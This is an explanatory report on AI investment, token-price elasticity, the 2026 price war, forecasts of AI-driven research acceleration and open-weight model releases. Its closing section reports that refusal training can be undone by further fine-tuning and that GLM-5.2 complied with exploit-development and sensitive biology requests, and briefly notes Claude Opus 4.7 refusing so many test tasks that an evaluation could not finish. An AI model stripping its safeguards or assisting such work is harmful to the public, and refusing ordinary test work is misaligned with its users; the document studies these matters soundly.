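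Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" because he expected companies to use efficiency gains to build better models while spending as much as before, or more, rather than to get the same performance for less money. It was also possible that cheap competitors would take so much revenue from the leading companies that those companies had to spend less.

### Investment from 2024 to 2026

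The table shows capital investment by the four largest American builders of data centres, in billions of dollars. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' results, and those for Microsoft and Meta include leased equipment. The 2026 forecasts are the midpoints of company guidance collected in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
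| Amazon | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 91 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 140 |
| Total | about 250 | about 410 | 730 |

Total investment nearly tripled in two years, so the investors who expected a smaller market for chips were wrong, at least over this period. The totals include spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, although Amazon's chief executive said most of the company's 2026 spending would go to AI. Amazon raised its spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

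Some of the extra money went to higher prices. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung, which makes memory chips for data centres, reached a record 72% margin early in the year because supply fell so far short of demand. Doubling investment therefore buys less than twice as much computing equipment, not counting improvements in the chips.

The companies are also running out of their own cash to invest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses will bring in. In October 2026 Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell 12.3% in a day, a loss of about $500 billion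 in market value. Investors now feared that AI companies were spending too much, less than two years after they had sold Nvidia shares because those companies might buy too few chips.

### The Jevons paradox

After Nvidia's share price fell, many commentators argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, citing the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons rejected the idea that using coal more efficiently would reduce the amount burned. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024). Efficiency made coal-powered work cheaper, so people found more uses for it, and total consumption rose.

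Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, customers buy a quantity Q = kp^(−ε) at price p, where k is a constant that reflects how much they want the product. Their total spending is then

spending = p × Q = kp^(1−ε).

At an elasticity above 1, a lower price raises total spending. For a tenfold fall in the price of tokens, the formula gives:

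| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | half |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 13 times as many | 1.3 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | double |

If the price fell because each token needs less compute, chip use, like revenue, rises only when elasticity is above one. At an elasticity of 1.3, customers buy twenty times as many tokens, each needing a tenth as much compute, so total compute doubles. But if sellers cut the price by accepting a thinner margin, each token needs as much compute as before, so chip use rises at any elasticity above zero, even if sellers' revenue falls. A price war could therefore help Nvidia while hurting the companies that buy its chips.

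The formula covers only inference, which customers pay for by the token. A developer decides how much to spend on training by estimating what a better model would be worth, which is hard to infer from the elasticity of demand for tokens.

### How demand responds to price

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices. The researchers tracked daily sales as those prices changed, which let them separate the effect of price from that of quality. They found that a seller that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.11% more tokens.

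This estimate is barely above the threshold, and the elasticity of the whole market is almost certainly lower, because a customer who switches from an expensive seller to a cheap one raises the cheap seller's sales without adding to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the paradox probably does not operate in the short run. They did not rule it out in the long run, since a business may need many months to decide how to use a cheaper model and build a product around it.

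*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity of 1.42 and presents it as confirmation of the paradox. But that figure comes from a simulation in which the price of tokens suddenly halves, so it follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real customers.

The longer trend on OpenRouter looks more like what Jevons described. The price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, and the number of tokens sold grew enormously. Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. As old abilities became cheap, customers moved to better models that cost about as much as the old ones once had. Much of the growth in spending therefore came from better products, so the elasticity formula, which holds quality constant, doesn't describe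 it.

Customers who used AI for programming chose models close to the frontier, while those who used it for translation chose much weaker ones. This matters to companies deciding whether to spend their savings on better models, because only some customers will pay for the improvement.

Rising investment does not settle the question either. If the elasticity is 0.7, a tenfold fall in price would on its own halve spending. But if better models and new uses also make customers want eight times as many tokens at any given price, spending rises fourfold. Somebody who saw only the falling price and the rising spending would calculate an elasticity of 1.6 and conclude that the paradox was proven. Companies also build data centres for customers they expect to have later, and may build them partly from fear of falling behind. To show that cheaper AI caused the boom, an economist would have to know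 how much companies would have invested if AI had stayed expensive.

### Testing Amodei's claim

Amodei's argument concerns training. He wrote in January 2025 that efficiency gains are "entirely devoted to training smarter models, limited only by the company's financial resources". Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but Anthropic's preparations for selling shares to the public in 2026 provided a way to test the claim on Amodei's own company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of two years:

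| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

The last row is Tom's Hardware's estimate, and it includes the compute that Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude. Even so, Anthropic did not treat cheaper training as a reason to spend less on it. If costs fell fourfold over the year, as Amodei guessed, Anthropic could have repeated its 2025 research for about $300 million, but it spent nearly twenty times that. OpenAI's budget also grew quickly. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's compute had tripled every year for three years,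 according to The Information (2026).

Customers received some of the savings. In September 2026, Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because it was more efficient and had a lower price. Anthropic also kept 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on training, either. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic said that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and it orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. A company in that position can't turn a new investment into a larger training run until the chips arrive. This makes efficiency gains more valuable than Amodei's account implies, because a better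 method works immediately on the chips a company already has.

### How cheap rivals could slow the frontier

A leading company's research budget can be written roughly as

i = mR + F,

where R is revenue, m is the share left after serving customers and paying other running costs, and F is money from investors and lenders. A cheap follower can reduce all three. It takes customers (R), forces the leader to cut prices (m), and gives investors a reason to doubt that the leader will ever earn back what it spends (F). If i falls far enough, the next model arrives later than it would have done, and this is the danger to the frontier that Marcus's prediction of price wars implied.

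A shorter lag makes the problem worse because the leader has less time to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and stops making a profit once a follower matches it. To recover the cost, the leader has to earn $250 million a month if the lag is 12 months, and $500 million a month if it is 6 months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models from three periods and found that open-weight models caught up in about half the time each period. They considered R1 almost irrelevant commercially, but judged that by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and office tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They also found that a leading company tends to jump ahead again at the start of each period, giving it a new product that nobody else can sell for a while.

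OpenAI looks more vulnerable than Anthropic to a loss of investor confidence. Its 2025 accounts, which the press obtained, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue covered less than two-fifths of costs, so OpenAI could not have kept up its research without outside money.

### The price war of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Flash on 31 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of running each model through its tests, which AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports along with their scores:

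| Model | Average cost per test | Score on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.03 | 50 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 57 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | at least 59 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | at least 59 |

Fable 5 cost 105 times as much as V4 Flash, but it was also considerably better. K3 is a more serious competitor to the leading models because it came much closer to them in ability and still cost less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Commentators began to describe a "death zone" of models that cost more than V4 Flash for the same ability or did less for the same price. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, companies whose models fell near that zone had to cut prices sharply or pay to build better ones.

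The leading companies did cut some prices. At the end of July, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic later abandoned a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to keep the model's revenue unchanged. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.7, that revenue would fall by 38%, although a single model can do better than this by taking customers from competitors. The timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI was responding only to V4 Flash, and greater efficiency may have paid for part of the cut.

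Those first cuts left out the most expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Economists at the Toulouse School of Economics had described a similar pattern (summarized in *How should AI be priced?*). In their model, customers who gain little from AI move to cheap open models, and those who gain most stay with the leader. The leader does best by lowering prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. Anthropic reduced the cost of Fable in September, but only by about 25% for typical work.

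OpenRouter's figures for August also suggest that followers had a much larger share of usage than of spending. Eight of the ten most-used models there were Chinese, but users still spent more on American models. Chinese models had the highest revenue in only seven of nearly thirty task types. OpenRouter handles a small and probably price-conscious part of the market, so Chinese models may have an even smaller share of spending elsewhere.

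The followers are also paying for the price war. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese companies were putting market share ahead of profit, and that ByteDance had offered some services at 99% below the usual price. Such prices can last only while someone covers the losses, so they are weak evidence that the underlying cost of AI has fallen as quickly as its price.

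### Anthropic's November filing

If cheap competitors were starving the frontier of money, Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 should have shown some sign of it. Revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter. That is growth of 47%, after a quarter in which revenue had more than doubled. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, having made its first operating profit, of $974 million, in the quarter before. (Its much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting effect of its own rising value.)

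The slowdown coincided with the price war, and cheaper models may have contributed to it, but lost customers do not explain the operating loss very well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that demand had exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at unusually high prices. A company losing most of its business to cheaper rivals would have had spare chips. The quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

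Investors had not lost interest either. On 18 November, Anthropic and its founders sold shares worth $81.3 billion, a record for a company's first public sale, even though technology shares had been falling. Buyers ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. However, Nvidia had agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, and it gets some of that money back when AI companies buy its chips.

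On this evidence, Amodei was closer to the truth than the investors who sold Nvidia. The leading companies have put far more money into research since DeepSeek, and each dollar buys more. Low-cost followers have lowered prices but not yet research budgets. Cheaper training may not have caused the increase in research spending, because the companies' models were also improving and attracting customers who had never paid for AI before.

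Anthropic's future spending is the main reason to be careful about extending this conclusion. The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, almost all for chips, data centres and other computing. Only about $70 billion of this falls due within a year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Paying the rest will depend on growth. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the equipment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about half to cover those five deals, not counting staff and other costs.

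Long contracts like these delay the effect of cheap competition on research. If followers took a large share of Anthropic's customers in 2027, the company would still owe money for chips it had ordered in 2026, and it would probably use them for training while it could. Cuts to research would come later, and might be abrupt if lenders and investors withdrew at the same time. Such a withdrawal might begin if strong open models from China made the leaders' investments harder to justify. Officials in Washington are concerned about that possibility, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Business Times.

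One company's difficulties would not be enough to slow progress at the frontier, because any of the leaders can produce the world's best model. Google is especially unlikely to run short of money, since its cloud business brought in only 18% of Alphabet's revenue in early 2026 and advertising can pay for research even if the price of tokens falls close to cost. The price war is more likely to reduce the number of companies at the frontier than to stop all of them. With fewer rivals close behind, the survivors might then feel less need to hurry.

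## Forecasting models and AI that improves AI

If training budgets, the price performance of chips and the efficiency of software grow each year by the factors g_i, g_h and g_a, the effective compute behind the best model grows by

g = g_i × g_h × g_a.

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs N times the effective compute of today's best model can then calculate the wait:

t = ln N / ln g years.

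The table below uses N = 10,000, a number invented for illustration. In the first four rows, higher spending and better chips together raise training compute fourfold a year. In the last row, only the chips improve, by 30% a year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years until the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves threefold a year | 12-fold | 3.7 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 40-fold | 2.5 |
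| Threefold, plus one unexpected tenfold gain | 12-fold | 2.8 |
| Threefold, and a competitor cheaply copies the best model | 12-fold | 3.7 |
| Threefold, and spending stops growing | 3.9-fold | 6.8 |

The unexpected gain saves 11 months, provided the leading company gets all of it. The same gain saved 20 months on a cost curve that falls fourfold a year. It saves less here because growing budgets would have covered part of the distance anyway. The copy saves nothing because it changes neither the goal nor the leader's rate of growth. The 40-fold row may be too optimistic, because it is safer to read the tenfold figure as a catch-up rate.

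How much the rate of software progress matters also depends on how the forecaster defines the goal. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model defined it as an amount of compute, based on comparisons with the human brain, and gave a median date of around 2050. In Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, Anson Ho cites blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how fast software improves.

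The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is less exposed to this error. Its model measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026, the group put the best AI at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year, and assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If the group learned that software had been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, its estimate of effective compute growth would rise, but so would its estimate of the compute needed for each point, and the two corrections would cancel out. A goal 30 points away would still take two years at the current pace.

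The rate of software progress matters more once AI starts to speed up research. If AI doubled the pace of software progress while compute kept growing fourfold a year, a threefold yearly software gain would become ninefold, and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast. If the software gain started at tenfold a year, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast, because software would account for more of the total.

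### When AI does the research

Falling costs could bring transformative AI much sooner through a software intelligence explosion. In this feedback loop, AI systems that do AI research make the software more efficient, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Ideas usually get harder to find, so the question is whether research speeds up enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and research speed rises in proportion to software efficiency. To double efficiency again, the AI researchers have to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), but they now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

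2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five go as follows:

| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Total time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but when r is below 1, software keeps improving more and more slowly. The formula cannot hold forever, because with r at 2 it would allow infinitely many doublings in under two years.

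Nobody has observed a research programme run entirely by AI, so researchers estimate r from the past. If both quantities grew steadily,

r = ln g_a / ln g_R,

where g_R is the yearly growth in cumulative research. According to Epoch AI, published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, so the historical evidence cannot say which row of the table is closest to reality.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study this feedback loop, point out that these estimates assume threefold yearly software progress, which they consider too low. Ho agrees, now prefers tenfold, and writes that the correction should raise r several-fold. But if research growth is unchanged, the formula raises r by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Any earlier estimate above 0.48 would then pass 1, the threshold for an explosion. However, an explosion depends on frontier progress, so if tenfold is mainly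 a catch-up rate, the corrected r is too high.

These estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, such as the 63% yearly growth in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If the total gain is threefold a year, removing that growth leaves 1.8-fold and lowers an estimate of r = 1 to 0.56. If the total gain is tenfold, Eth and Davidson's correction raises the same estimate to 2.1, and removing the growth leaves about sixfold and lowers the estimate to 1.65. So two people could start from the same published figure, both allow for the effect of scale, and still disagree about whether an explosion is possible.

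AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but not in large ones. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

They might also get around the shortage by choosing experiments better, discovering methods that improve quickly with scale, or concentrating on better data and practice tasks, which may depend less on large training runs. Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have made them already. That argument is weaker if AI researchers are much more capable or numerous than human ones. After weighing these arguments, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a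 year. At the normal rate of tenfold a year, that would take five years.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

AI already speeds up the people who do AI research, but estimates of how much vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also said that well-informed Anthropic employees probably believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

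There are good reasons to distrust the surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. METR had also measured software developers directly and found speed-ups of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, but thought these were underestimates because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

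Anthropic's contributors were also producing eight times as much code. In July, METR (2026) published a method for converting this into a speed-up for research as a whole. Let g be the speed-up in coding, β the share of researchers' time that coding used to take, and σ how easily they can substitute coding for other work. Their overall speed-up U is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

and the increase in code output is M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). When coding becomes cheaper, researchers change how much of it they do, so the increase in code doesn't directly reveal how much faster they code. But METR noticed that an eightfold increase gives nearly the same U for a wide range of σ. If coding used to take 30% of their time, for instance, U comes out at 1.8 to 1.9 whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. Eight times as much code would therefore mean that researchers work less than twice as fast. The method also assumes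 that the extra code is as valuable as the old.

Faster researchers do not speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because experiments still need chips. The most direct evidence on the company's overall pace came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. The team compared recent progress with the pace before October 2025:

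| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| METR's calculation including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3–3) |

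METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and did little research on its own. In informal polls, they also estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

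If these numbers are right, software progress must have sped up even more than overall progress. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, with fourfold growth in compute and threefold in software. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 144-fold growth a year. If compute still grew fourfold, software would have to improve 36-fold a year, more than three times its old pace on the same scale. That rate would be surprisingly high for a company at the frontier, which is one reason to ask whether the index exaggerates.

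METR thought the index might overstate the acceleration, because it covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. METR's earlier period began in March 2024, so it includes months before and after that change. A comparison with only the months after it might show a smaller acceleration.

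Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment for its work but depends on companies for access and gets free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to improve quickly. Its chief executive had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and a report of dangerous acceleration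 would support that call.

METR's finding also had consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a twofold speed-up as a "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

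In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real work than in benchmark tests. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts built on benchmarks implied. This is compatible with METR's main finding, since AI can help researchers a good deal without finishing long projects alone. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that extend the trend until AI needs no human researchers, because that would require the long, poorly defined work in which Naam finds AI weakest. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published anything as detailed.

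### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project became widely known for a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses humans. The group has revised its forecasts several times since, and it uses three milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
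- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives the median dates of two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The milestones differ between rows, so only some of the dates are directly comparable.

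| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

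The forecasts first moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The group had believed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but new results for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. The tasks it must complete with an 80% success rate went from those that take a person three years to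 those that take one.

In August, the group added a simpler method that starts from how much AI speeds up coding. If U₀ is the speed-up today, U* is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and U − 1 doubles every d months, then the automated coder arrives after

t = d × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's estimates of U₀ = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 give 21 months, or about May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to the 3.5 months suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys brings the date forward to about November 2027. Lowering today's speed-up to 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured among developers, delays it to about May 2029. The formula does not include the yearly fall in the cost of AI, which affects the result indirectly through the rate at which models improve.

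The group's full model adds the feedback from AI research to software progress. In August, the group also began to account for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the explosion argument, for example, a doubling that should take six weeks in theory cannot happen that quickly if the training run alone takes three months.

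In August, forecasts based on the length of coding tasks, coding speed-ups and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Less than three months later, the group changed its dates substantially because of the METR assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's numbers as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

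All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
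| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | during 2027 |
| The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results are less independent than they look in the table, because most depend heavily on recent data from one company and some use the same staff reports. Davidson's model assumes an explosion from the start, so it cannot be evidence that one will happen. The February date comes from the few simulations that predicted November's acceleration. All of them were runs of a model that its makers say was wrong, for reasons they have not settled. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. The simple extrapolations, which mostly point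 to the second half of 2027, seem more reasonable, but they still assume that the recent pace reflects real progress in research and that no new obstacle will appear.

METR saw no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The analysis behind the conclusion is redacted.

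Other forecasters also revised their forecasts, though not all by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so forecasters surprised by METR's report should have revised their forecasts earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes this remark but reports that even most people worried about such risks expect them to be a few years away.

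### Whether cheap models changed anyone's dates

None of these revisions cites DeepSeek or a later cheap model as a reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median shifted later by a year between summer 2024 and April 2025, during which DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The models listed in the April 2026 update all came from leading American companies, and the November update followed a study of Anthropic. Amodei kept his dates after R1. The best-documented forecasts moved for other reasons, though somebody may have changed a private estimate because of DeepSeek.

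In August, the AI Futures Project checked an earlier prediction about how far Chinese models lag behind the best American ones. *AI 2027* had predicted a gap of about six months, and the group now measured about seven. Ho likewise thinks fast software progress makes R1's quick arrival less surprising.

Cheap models have influenced the debate about an explosion more indirectly, as part of the evidence for Ho's tenfold estimate and so for a larger r. A cheap model can therefore change a forecast by changing what researchers believe about the speed of software progress, even if it does not advance the frontier.

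If AI has doubled the pace at the leading companies, a seven-month lag now equals 14 months of progress at the old rate. A follower would need to speed up its own research to keep the gap in ability from growing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if an American company built one soon. A stolen AI researcher would be more useful than a copy of an ordinary model, because the follower could use it to improve its own models, as far as its chip supply allowed.

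## Open-weight models in 2026 and the time left to defenders

Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. During 2026, several companies, most of them Chinese, gave away models that would have been among the best in the world a few months earlier. For most abilities, this means cheap software. Catastrophe becomes a concern when the models can break into computer networks or help someone work with dangerous microbes.

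| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 753 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | late August | 753 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November | 2.8 trillion |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December | 1.1 trillion |

V4-Pro was one of China's two largest models until K3 appeared, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The two GLM models are the same size because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model further, as it explains in *GLM-5.3*. K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts that uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

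None of these models fits on a home computer. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 needs the memory of six Nvidia H200 chips, and K3.1 Pro needs the memory of twenty. But anyone can rent these chips by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model. Willison (2026) found seven companies selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, fix reported weaknesses, and withdraw the model, because all requests pass through its computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the behaviour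 it trained into the model, such as declining harmful requests. AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often reverse this behaviour easily by training the model further.

A release is also permanent in another way. A company can replace a closed model with a safer version, but a safer open-weight version only joins the copies that people have already downloaded. If B₁, B₂ and so on are a given dangerous ability in each open-weight model released so far, then what the public can obtain is

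available ability = max(B₁, B₂, B₃, …),

and this can only stay the same or rise.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven even before anyone altered them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyber or biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The wording of the requests probably explains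 much of the difference between the two results for GLM-5.2.

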